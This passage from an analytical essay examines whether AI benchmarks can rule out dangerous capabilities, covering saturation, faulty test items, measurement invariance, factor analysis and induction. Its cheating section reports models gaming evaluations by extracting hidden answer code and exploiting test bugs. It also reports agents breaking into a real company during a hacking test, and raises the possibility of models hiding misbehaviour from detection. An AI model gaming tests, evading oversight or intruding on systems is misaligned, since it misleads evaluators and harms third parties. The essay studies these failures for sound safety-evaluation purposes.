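Opus 4.6 also reached the ceiling of tests that Anthropic used for a release decision. The company's safety policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. To rule this out, Anthropic had collected shorter research tasks, reasoning that a model that can't do most of them can't do the whole job.

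Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it passed the thresholds on most of these tasks. It scored 0.61 on one set of research problems, where a score below 0.60 would have ruled the capability out. On another task, it made a piece of code 427 times faster using an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimates that a human expert needs around 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold improvement. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling the capability out, and said that its decision rested "primarily" on a survey of its own staff.

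In the survey, 16 people judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. At first, eleven said this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" and reports that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 out of 16.

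METR found this evidence inadequate in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all sixteen respondents could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%. The survey stated that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and the heading over the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, and one of them never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It also agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based this on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use.

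The survey was better than the tests in one respect, since it was about the criterion itself, the job of a researcher. But evaluators can check a test against what earlier models could do, and there was no comparable record of how good these sixteen people were at such forecasts. METR doubts that they would be well calibrated, because its research on software developers found that people misjudge how much AI affects their work. Anthropic itself called this rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model".

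The same thing happened in cybersecurity, where Anthropic had no formal threshold. Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises, when given 30 attempts at each exercise. Anthropic's testers saw abilities that its benchmarks did not capture, including some the company had expected only from later models.

### Faulty questions

In the examples so far, the highest possible score was 100%. In practice it is often lower, because some questions have a wrong answer in the key or an automatic check that rejects correct solutions.

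Suppose 5% of the questions on a benchmark are faulty in this way and every model fails them. The table shows what happens as models get better at the sound questions.

| Sound questions solved | Score | Share of failures due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

The faults are the same in all three rows. An evaluator who looked through the weakest model's failures would mostly find things it couldn't do, but most of the strongest model's failures come from the faults rather than from limits in its abilities.

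SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that human engineers had checked and found solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had developed the set, published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. They make up about 16% of the whole set, so if no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. In the same month, Anthropic reported scores between 80% and 81% for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The three models may have been equally good at repairing software, but they may also have been close to the same ceiling created by the flawed tests.

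OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in the models' training data. A model that reproduces the original repair from its training data could pass a test that wrongly rejects every other repair, so a score above 84% would be even harder to interpret. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Mathematics has had similar trouble. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems, many at research level, maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Having experts write the problems evidently doesn't guarantee a sound test, and errors are probably harder to find in problems that few people can solve.

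These faults are dangerous for a rule-out inference because they make a model look weaker than it is. In one case in Anthropic's system card, very few of them would have changed the result. Anthropic uses the 45 problems in SWE-bench Verified that it estimates would take an engineer over an hour, and its threshold is an average of more than 50%, or 22.5 problems. Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24, just below the threshold. If three of the 45 had tests that no correct solution could pass, the model solved 21.24 out of 42, which is 50.6%. Anthropic describes the 45 as valid, and it had already adopted the safeguards required at this threshold, so no decision depended on the result. But a developer that relies on a score this close to a threshold needs to know whether each question is valid.

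Such faults are common. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors and ambiguities in the tasks of τ-Bench Airline, in which a model handles requests from simulated airline customers, had lowered the measured performance of leading models by nearly 50% on a measure that requires five successes in five attempts. The paper also cites a scoring error in one of the task collections used to calculate METR's time horizon, which had lowered the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on.

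In the saturation study, 40 of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems. In slides for a conference talk on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it gives people false confidence that a question about capability has been settled.

### Cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

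The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If evaluators count cheating as failure, they assume the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which they don't know because it didn't try. If they count it as success, they credit the model with a skill it didn't show. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

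A better option is to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp, a benchmark in which models search the web for facts that are hard to find. Improved checks found 11 more problems that a group of cooperating copies of Opus 4.6 had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still got 8 of them right. For those problems at least, counting every shortcut as a failure would have understated what the model could do. The correction only lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%, so a few shortcuts don't always spoil a benchmark. They matter much more for METR's horizon, which depends on a small number of long tasks.

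METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend may be good evidence, but it would have supported much the same conclusion before METR ran any tasks.

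In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Whatever they scored on the exercises, their successful attack on a real company is much closer to the criterion than any exercise.

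### Which failures are visible

An evaluator who plots the scores of successive models can tell when a benchmark is nearing its ceiling, because the scores bunch up near the maximum. A ceiling is also unlikely to make the evaluator wrongly rule out a capability, because a model at the ceiling has a high score. When Opus 4.6 passed Anthropic's thresholds, the company had to look for other evidence, and it published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

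Faulty questions are harder to notice. They are equally faulty for every model, so they have no break point of their own, but they lower the ceiling, which brings its break point forward. In a plot of total scores, the lowered ceiling looks like a limit on what models can do. Suppose a developer rules out a capability whenever a model scores below 90% on a benchmark where 16% of the questions are impossible to pass. No model can reach 90% without cheating, so the developer could go on ruling out the capability for every model it builds. Someone has to read the questions and the failed solutions to find the faulty ones. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should routinely read the logs of test runs, since a pass or fail doesn't show how the model got there.

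More capable models can find more ways to cheat, but METR thinks the rate of cheating also depends on a model's tendencies, the prompts, and the exact wording of the tasks. Two equally capable models could therefore get very different scores, so a benchmark can lose validity without failing at any particular capability level. Evaluators are more likely to notice cheating if the model does it openly and they look carefully. Undetected cheating raises the score, which usually makes the model look more capable than it is. That is a problem for anyone who buys the model, but less so for evaluators trying to rule out a capability. They could wrongly rule it out if they catch the cheating, count it as failure, and then treat the low score as an accurate measure of what the model can do.

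METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It adds that it could become more worried if future models showed far less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean set of logs is therefore ambiguous in a way that a messy one isn't. (The same is true of a low score if the model knew it was being tested.)

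Whether anyone notices a benchmark's failure matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a low-scoring model's chance of carrying out the attack rose from 2% to 50% once the benchmark had failed. A developer who knows about the failure will act on the 50% figure, perhaps by delaying the release or adding safeguards. A developer who doesn't know will act on the 2% figure, even though the model is just as dangerous.

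### Would harder tests solve the problem?

Evaluators can write harder questions, check them properly and close the loopholes, which works for a while. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only 8 of the 60 benchmarks did so.

But each new round of questions costs more than the last. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about a hundred thousand dollars, which seemed a lot to many academics in 2024. Opus 4.6 answers 91% of its hardest subset correctly. To extend a measure like METR's, evaluators might want 50 new tasks that each take an expert 32 hours. Having two experts attempt each task to establish how long it takes would require 3,200 hours of work. This would probably cost over a million dollars, not including the cost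 of writing the tasks.

A large AI company could easily afford that, but it can't recover the time spent making the tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every three to four months, as METR's estimates since 2023 suggest, models will go from 12 hours to 32 in roughly four to six months. New tasks of that length could be only moderately difficult by the time they are ready. Longer tasks also create more opportunities for scoring mistakes and cheating.

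Some cybersecurity testers want a different kind of test. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He wants benchmarks that measure long attacks in realistic environments and the effort and money they take. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but such tests would be closer to the criterion than a capture-the-flag exercise.

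Even a harder test with no faults would not solve the inductive problem. The evidence that scores track the criterion comes from the old benchmark, so evaluators would have to collect new evidence for the new one. Giving the new test to the models they have already checked against the criterion wouldn't be enough. If the test is hard enough for the next model, those older models will fail nearly all of it, so their results would help evaluators interpret scores near zero but not a score of 40%.

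## Whether a score means the same thing in weak and strong models

A benchmark with enough hard questions, no errors and no loopholes can still mislead evaluators if a score of 40% means something different for a new model than for an old one. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare test scores between age groups, or between native and non-native speakers, and they have precisely defined the condition that rules it out.

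### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if its scores relate to the trait it measures in the same way in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the exact definition from a 1993 paper by William Meredith. With *S* for the score, θ for the trait and *g* for the group, it comes to this:

P(*S* | θ, *g*) = P(*S* | θ) for every θ and every *g*.

A test is invariant across groups if people of equal ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. The groups can still differ in average ability. An arithmetic test can be invariant even though adults usually outscore children on it, because adults are usually better at arithmetic.

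For benchmarks, the groups can be generations of models. Sühr and colleagues give a reason to doubt that invariance holds between models. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A developer who trains a model further on law will raise its average score, but this would not show that the model's general intelligence has risen. If developers train each generation on different material, the same average can reflect different abilities.

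Invariance is close to the constant-validity hypothesis, but it concerns which scores to expect from a given ability, while constant validity concerns what to conclude from a given score. Suppose that ability has a standard deviation of 1 within each generation, with an average of 0 in the old generation and 2 in the new one. In either generation, a model's score is its ability plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the test is perfectly invariant. If a model from the old generation scores 1, noise probably raised its score a little, and the best estimate of its ability is 0.8. If a model from the new generation scores 1, noise probably lowered its score, and the best estimate is 1.2.

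Even on an invariant test, a low score is slightly weaker evidence of low ability when the model comes from a strong generation. A more accurate test reduces this difference. Evaluators also need the trait to lead to the criterion in the same way for every generation, which invariance doesn't guarantee.

### Checking one question at a time

Psychologists often look for violations by comparing groups on single questions. In the simplest version, the result *X* on a question depends on ability like this:

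*X* = α + λθ + ε.

Here α is a baseline, λ (the "loading") is how strongly the result depends on ability, and ε is noise. If α or λ differs between generations, the question is not invariant. Evaluators can check this by comparing results on the question for older and newer models that have equal ability according to the rest of the test. The table shows three hypothetical questions.

| Question | Older models of lower / higher ability | Newer models of lower / higher ability | Possible explanation |
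|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% / 70% | 40% / 70% | No violation |
| B | 40% / 70% | 60% / 90% | The answer has leaked into the training data, which raises α |
| C | 40% / 70% | 55% / 55% | Newer models use a tool that works equally well for all of them, so λ is zero |

Questions B and C show what psychologists call differential item functioning, where people or models of equal ability have different chances of success because they belong to different groups.

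For example, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of them, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. A model that knew just as much but never refused would have scored much higher, so Claude's low score doesn't show that it lacked dangerous knowledge.

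Models with nearly equal totals can also differ in which questions they get right. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) covers 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. Two models of the same size differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one was better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at a logic puzzle. Another pair, both variants of one small model, got 109 and 113 right out of 250 on a task about humorous misspellings. One did better when the correct option was A, and the other when it was C.

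Evaluators can match models across generations only where their abilities overlap. They can compare a large old model with a small new one, but the strongest new model has no older counterpart. Even if a score means the same thing in the matched models, the break hypothesis could still be true for more capable ones.

The other limit is that a violation affecting every question equally can't be detected. In the item-response formula, the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If every question became easier for newer models by the same amount, perhaps because all the answers had leaked, the results would be the same as if the models had more ability. Psychologists get around this by choosing some questions as anchors and assuming that their difficulty hasn't changed. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests doing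 this with tasks that appear in successive versions of a public leaderboard. The scores alone can't justify this assumption, as Goodman's riddle would lead us to expect. Evaluators have to defend it with other facts, for example by showing that the anchor questions never appeared online.

Such checks seem to be rare for benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that psychologists have tested surveys for invariance between languages, but that apparently nobody has systematically tested language model benchmarks in this way.

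### A correlation that comes from a shared trend

Evaluators more often support a benchmark by showing that its scores correlate with a more direct measure of danger, but this evidence can be much weaker than it looks.

Suppose that a quantity *T*, the general state of AI progress, rises from one generation to the next and has a variance of 9 across all the models tested. A model's benchmark score is *T* plus random noise with a variance of 1. How dangerous it is, on a suitable scale, is also *T* plus noise with a variance of 1, and the two kinds of noise are independent. The score and the danger each have a variance of 10, and they share a variance of 9, so the correlation between them is:

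9 / √(10 × 10) = 0.9.

Models released at the same time have the same *T*, so among them only the two unrelated noises vary and the correlation is 0. Once we know a model's release date, its score gives no further information about how dangerous it is, even though most people would take the overall correlation of 0.9 as strong support for the benchmark.

This matters most for a new model with a disappointing score. Suppose the average of *T* is 0, the new generation has a *T* of 6, and the policy threshold is a danger level of 5. A model from this generation scores only 4. An evaluator who relies on the overall correlation would estimate its danger at 3.6, with about a 15% chance of exceeding the threshold. The correct estimate is 6, with an 84% chance. The probability of danger given the score therefore depends on the model's generation, so the constant-validity hypothesis is false even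 though the correlation is 0.9.

The correlation will also last only as long as *T* keeps driving both quantities. If developers started training models specifically to find software flaws, cyber danger could rise much faster than scores on a general benchmark, and nobody could have predicted this from past scores. In a well-known example from Sober, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries. They correlate strongly, but lowering bread prices would not lower the sea level.

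But a low correlation among models from the same period doesn't prove that a benchmark is useless. If those models hardly differ in ability, the differences in their scores will be mostly noise, even on an excellent test. A fair check needs models from the same period that differ a lot in size or training.

### Removing size and release date

Real benchmarks correlate strongly with one another, and several researchers have tried to measure how much of this correlation comes from a trend. They use factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations among many scores.

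Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then fitted an S-shaped curve relating each task's scores to model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), and correlated the parts of the scores that the curves didn't explain. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size accounts for part of the agreement between tasks but not most of it, whereas in the example above, removing the trend removed all of the agreement. Parameter count is a rough measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training data, so some of the remaining correlation could still come from a trend with scale.

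In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. A curve based on model size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the general ability others have described is really a stand-in for size.

His results support this only in part, because model size explains less than half of the dominant factor. That factor also split into three main factors when he allowed for an S-shaped relation between ability and scores, even when the analysis included no information about size. The three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation.

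One of his experiments comes close to testing whether validity extends to stronger models. For each task in turn, he estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 tasks. He fitted the relation between these abilities and that task's scores using the lowest 80% of the scores, then used it to predict the top 20%. The table gives the mean squared prediction error on four tasks for his own statistical model, which takes size into account.

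| Task | Error for the lowest 80% | Error for the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction (ordering objects from clues) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Ruin names (humorous misspellings) | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Temporal sequences (finding free time in a schedule) | 1.69 | 5.88 |
| Web of lies (working out who tells the truth) | 0.48 | 4.84 |

Extrapolation worked for most tasks and failed badly for a few. On 13 of the 19 tasks, the error was smaller for the top scorers, probably in part because their scores were closer together. It was larger on the other six, and ten times as large on the web of lies task. Selecting models for their high scores also selects lucky ones, which makes their scores harder to predict, but luck alone is unlikely to explain why the error grew so much on some tasks and not at all on others.

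That leaderboard covered open models from early 2025 or before. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studies much stronger models, using a leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The data covered 421 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, on twelve benchmarks. Four of these were "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customers. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results come from those.

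Zhu extracted three factors, the first of which accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor (R² = 0.505). After he adjusted every benchmark for release date, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%. He had predicted a fall of at least 15 points before he began, so he reported the prediction as failed. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no fall. When he used only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points.

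Zhu points out that adjusting for date removes real improvement along with everything else that changed over time. If newer models are better at banking tasks because they are more capable, the adjustment removes that gain too. The fall is therefore an estimate of how much of the first factor is correlated with date, not of how much of that part is spurious.

He also tested whether the economic benchmarks measure anything separate, and got conflicting answers. His structural test was whether they form a factor of their own. They didn't, because the data supported only one factor. His predictive test was whether three factors predict a benchmark that he had left out better than a simple average of the other scores does. They did, slightly. The average predicted 77% of the variation in economic scores and the three factors 81%. (This held for the linear methods that predicted best, and reversed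 for methods based on decision trees.)

The two answers are compatible, because with 96 configurations a second factor has to be fairly large before it can be distinguished from chance, but even a small one can improve predictions. A developer therefore shouldn't drop a specialised danger test just because a factor analysis finds one dominant factor.

The number of factors also depends on the method. Allowing for S-shaped relations broke up the dominant factor in Kearns's data, but the same kind of transformation raised the dominant factor's share to 91.8% in Zhu's. The two used different models, benchmarks and settings, so neither result shows how many abilities language models really have.

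### Tests that agree whatever their labels

A new cyber benchmark may rank models in the same order as an established one even if the two don't both measure skill at hacking. The reason for caution comes from Desai and colleagues, who tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight because of ceiling effects or formatting problems and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

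Among capability benchmarks, two with the same label agreed no more closely than two with different labels. The difference between the average correlations was 0.00, excluding summarisation, which did stand apart. A reasoning test therefore predicts results on a knowledge test about as well as it predicts results on another reasoning test. If this also holds for cyber benchmarks, which the study hardly covered, agreement between two of them is little evidence that they measure hacking in particular.

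Safety benchmarks with the same label, by contrast, often agreed only weakly. Among tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were frequently close to zero or negative. The scoring method mattered more than the label. Benchmarks on which another language model judges the answers resembled one another whatever they were supposed to measure. Weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the tests are bad, since words like "bias" cover several things.

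Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, and eight of their nine main results held in both groups. So the pattern of agreement has been fairly stable as models improved. But rankings can stay the same even when scores change. If leaked answers raised every newer model's score by ten points, the order of those models would not change, but a fixed threshold would become much easier to pass.

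### Difficulty for people and for models

Benchmark designers usually judge difficulty by what people find difficult. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this assumption on several families of models, up to about the level of GPT-4. Questions that people found harder were generally harder for the models too, so human difficulty remained a useful guide on average. But larger and more heavily tuned models made some mistakes on even the easiest questions.

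A person who fails at simple arithmetic probably can't do calculus. That inference is weaker for a model that makes scattered mistakes at every level. An evaluator who rules out an advanced skill because a model failed some elementary exercises assumes that tasks that are easier for people are also easier for models.

Zhou and several of the same colleagues later tried to describe difficulty without relying on any particular group of test-takers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces 18 scales for the demands a question makes, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. According to *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this work, a language model uses written rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 on every scale. A model's ability on a scale corresponds to the level of demand it can meet.

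The researchers report that these ratings, together with a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, predict success on individual questions well, even on unfamiliar benchmarks. They also used the ratings to check which demands common benchmarks actually place on models. Because the ratings don't depend on which models take the test, they can't drift as models improve, and they might serve as anchors for comparing generations of models.

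Fixed demand ratings alone can't settle whether a score means the same thing in weak and strong models. The system that predicts success has to learn from existing models how demands relate to results, and a stronger model could solve a question without meeting a demand listed in the rubric. A rating of 4 for spatial reasoning would then no longer describe what the question requires of that model.

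### Ability tests among the most able people

Psychologists have studied for a century whether tests work differently for the most able people. In 1927 Charles Spearman, who had proposed that one general ability underlies all mental tests, reported that test scores correlated less closely with one another among more able children, a pattern now known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. In 1989 Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel divided the samples for two standard intelligence tests into ability groups and found correlations roughly twice as high in the lowest group as in the highest.

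If the same happened with AI models, a general score would become a poorer guide to any particular skill as models improved. Krakauer's preliminary finding is that a single dimension has accounted for less of the variation since reasoning models arrived, which would fit this pattern. Zhu's 2026 data fit it less well, since one factor still dominated among leading models.

Critics of the law replied that many tests have too few hard questions for able people, and that this alone can lower the correlations between test scores in that group. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the decline remains after correcting for the shortage of hard questions.

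A test can still predict achievement among the most able people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded in the United States in 1971, followed people who had scored in about the top 1% for their age in mathematics. They had taken the SAT, a university entrance exam, at around age 13, when many of its questions were still difficult for them. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues found that even within this group, the top quarter of scorers later earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter.

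A Swedish study from 2023 seems to point the other way, but it reports the average ability of people at a given wage, while an evaluator interpreting a score needs the average outcome at a given score. Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared the ability scores of about 59,000 men at military conscription with their later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to around €60,000 a year and then levelled off. If luck or family background matters more for very high pay, ability can level off among top earners even though more able people still earn more on average.

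Correlations should also be weaker among top scorers, because their scores vary less. Suppose that test scores correlate at 0.5 with later success in the whole population and that both follow a bell curve. Among the 1% with the highest scores, the correlation falls to about 0.18. An extra point still predicts as much extra success for them as for everyone else, so researchers who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that the test had stopped working. They could make the same mistake with a group of leading AI models that all have similar scores.

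The studies of gifted children are encouraging because a test with enough difficult questions remained useful well above the level of ordinary test-takers. They are only a rough precedent for AI, because the most able people have much the same kind of brain as everyone else, while two generations of models can differ in their training data, training methods and available tools.

### The case for relying on a general factor

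The dominant factor can produce misleading correlations, but it can also be a reason to expect validity to carry over. If one general ability largely determines how well a model does at law, programming and customer service, it probably strongly affects how well the model hacks too. A model that scored low on a broad set of tests would then be unlikely to be an excellent hacker, even if it was newer than any model evaluators had checked.

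The general factor also reappears across different sets of models and tests. Zhu cites a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac that found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests given to 591 models. The average was 0.79 in Zhu's own set of stronger models. A regularity that holds across such changes is a better candidate for projection than one found in a single benchmark.

His predictive test also counts against the idea that the factor is merely a trend. Release date and scale alone predicted 46% of the variation in economic scores, compared with 77% for the average of the other benchmarks. In the example with *T*, scores would have added nothing to the date. For leading models, they evidently add a lot. (The other benchmarks included the remaining economic ones, so this is not a prediction from academic tests alone.)

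I would not dismiss this as an artefact of the calendar.

 

Even so, a prediction that is good on average can be too imprecise for a decision near a threshold. The average of the other scores predicted economic results with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If errors follow a bell curve, a model with a predicted score one standard deviation below a threshold has about a 2% chance of being above it, and a model half a standard deviation below has about a 15% chance. A general factor therefore supports a rule-out inference much better when the predicted score is far below the threshold than when it is close.

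These errors also come from predicting one benchmark from others, using models within the range that Zhu studied. Sühr and colleagues warn that benchmarks may agree because they all reflect the computation used in training, which might or might not amount to intelligence. Logical deduction and web of lies belong to the same benchmark, and both correlate positively with general performance, but Kearns's predictions for the top 20% were about as good as for the rest on logical deduction and far worse on web of lies. A developer who relies on a general factor to rule out a dangerous skill needs some reason to think the skill will be as predictable in stronger models as logical deduction was.

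## When a different skill becomes the limiting factor

Chemists can establish the melting point of an element from a few samples because samples of an element generally share their physical properties. *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) gives the example of bismuth, an element: some samples melt at 271°C, so all samples do. The inference "some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do" has the same form but is weak, because "wax" is a general name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, whose physical properties vary.

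On this approach, a regularity is projectible because of some fact about the things it describes. To decide whether a benchmark will work for stronger models, we would have to find out why high-scoring models have been more dangerous than low-scoring ones, and whether the same cause will still operate in stronger models.

### Kinds and what holds them together

Quine (1969) used similarity to explain why we prefer "green" to "grue". Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones if one of the grue ones is blue, so green things form a kind and grue things don't. He admitted that this sense of similarity is subjective, but argued that natural selection has favoured creatures whose sense of similarity leads to correct predictions. He also argued that scientists gradually replace this sense with better standards.

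People did not evolve around language models, so their sense of which models are alike, or of how a model resembles a human expert, could easily mislead them. Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, from the late 1980s and 1990s, helps explain how. For Boyd, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because a shared cause keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, have similar anatomy and behaviour because of common descent and interbreeding, even though there may be no single feature they all share. We can expect the next member to have the usual properties as long as the cause is still at work.

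Human experts are a cluster of this type. Someone who can answer difficult virology questions can probably also work in a laboratory, because people usually learn both skills in the same degree. A language model learns mainly from text, so it lacks the cause that links the two skills in people. An examiner who infers a model's practical ability from its answers is relying on a regularity observed in people.

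Muhammad Ali Khalidi's version is also causal, but it requires only that a few core properties cause many others. No mechanism has to keep the properties together, as with an electron's charge and mass. Khalidi also stresses that scientists revise their categories until the members share properties that support new generalisations. For example, "fish" once included whales. Burke, in *Qualities, Universals, Kinds, and the New Riddle of Induction*, treats that mistake as similar to grue, because people looked at too few of the animals' features and this restriction played the same role as the date in Goodman's definition. A test that covers only what a model knows restricts the evidence in a similar way.

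Some philosophers think that induction can work without natural kinds. In *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, Thorn and Schurz (2024) argue that if the sample is random and being sampled doesn't change a thing's properties, projecting green-like properties is reliable and projecting grue-like ones is not. They add that natural properties give more reliable results when the sample is small, which matters to evaluators because they have usually checked only a few models against the criterion. But the evaluators' bigger problem is that their sample isn't random, because a model that nobody has built yet had no chance of being in it.

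### Local facts and the regress objection

Norton agrees that green emeralds and bismuth have something in common that grue emeralds and wax lack, but he doesn't think a general rule about natural kinds can capture it. Nobody has a universal account of which kinds are natural, and in practice scientists find out by looking at the central terms of their best theories. Kinds also differ in how well they support an inference. Sulphur, for example, is an element, but it has several forms with different melting points.

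His material theory therefore uses no universal rules. Each induction relies on facts about its own subject for its justification, and he calls these facts its material postulate. For bismuth, the postulate is that samples of an element generally share their physical properties. If the postulate is true, it justifies the induction even if the person making the induction doesn't know that it's true.

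The theory has a practical advantage for evaluators. They can investigate a particular claim, such as "lack of knowledge is the only thing that stops these users from succeeding", more easily than they can judge how reliable arguments of the form "it worked for twelve models, so it will work for the next" are in general. Norton describes this as moving the risk from the form of the inference to a fact, where people can assess the risk and collect evidence to reduce it.

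The main objection is that people know the licensing facts by induction too. Chemists learned that elements are uniform by examining samples of some elements and generalising. That induction needs its own licensing fact, which is also known by induction and needs another, and this regress looks like Hume's problem again.

Norton replies that tracing these facts back is an ordinary part of giving reasons in science. It does not lead to an endless series of inductions about inductions, as he thinks happens when somebody tries to justify a universal rule. He leaves open where the chain ends. It might end in plain facts of experience, and he claims only that nobody has shown the regress to be infinite or harmful. In *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* (2013), he adds that the objection assumes an untenable hierarchy in which each general fact must rest on less general ones.

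In *A Tale of Two Nortons*, Skeels describes a shorter way to stop the regress by appealing to facts, which, unlike beliefs, don't need justifying. A fact may be enough to make an induction good, but a developer also needs to know that the induction is good. If a company releases a model because it assumes, without evidence, that novices will fail in the laboratory, it is merely lucky if the assumption is true.

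Norton's reply to the regress is more convincing for chemistry than for benchmarks. Atomic theory, spectroscopy and two centuries of industrial practice support the uniformity of elements. The evidence that a cyber exercise requires the same skills as a real attack often comes only from weaker models, as in the comparison with quus. The regress may be harmless in principle, but here it quickly ends at the same evidence the induction started from.

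*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues that the main disputes about induction concern the standards and aims people should adopt. If so, two evaluators could agree on all the facts about a benchmark and still disagree about how much evidence a release requires.

### Knowledge multiplied by execution

Suppose a dangerous project succeeds only if the plan is right and the person carrying it out makes no serious mistake. Let *k* be the probability that a model gives its user a correct plan. Let *h* be the probability that the user, with whatever practical help the model can give, carries out a correct plan successfully. Then:

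P(success) = *k* × *h*.

A knowledge test measures *k*. The table shows three successive models.

| Model | Knowledge, *k* | Execution, *h* | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Later, with much more knowledge | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Newest, with the same knowledge but much better practical help | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

For the early and later models, the chance of success is always 0.05 times *k*. An evaluator who checked a hundred such models would find a perfect correlation between the test and the criterion. On the constant-validity hypothesis, the newest model should succeed 4.5% of the time, like the previous model with the same score, but it succeeds ten times as often. This is a break in the sense defined earlier, caused by an ordinary change in a skill that the test doesn't measure.

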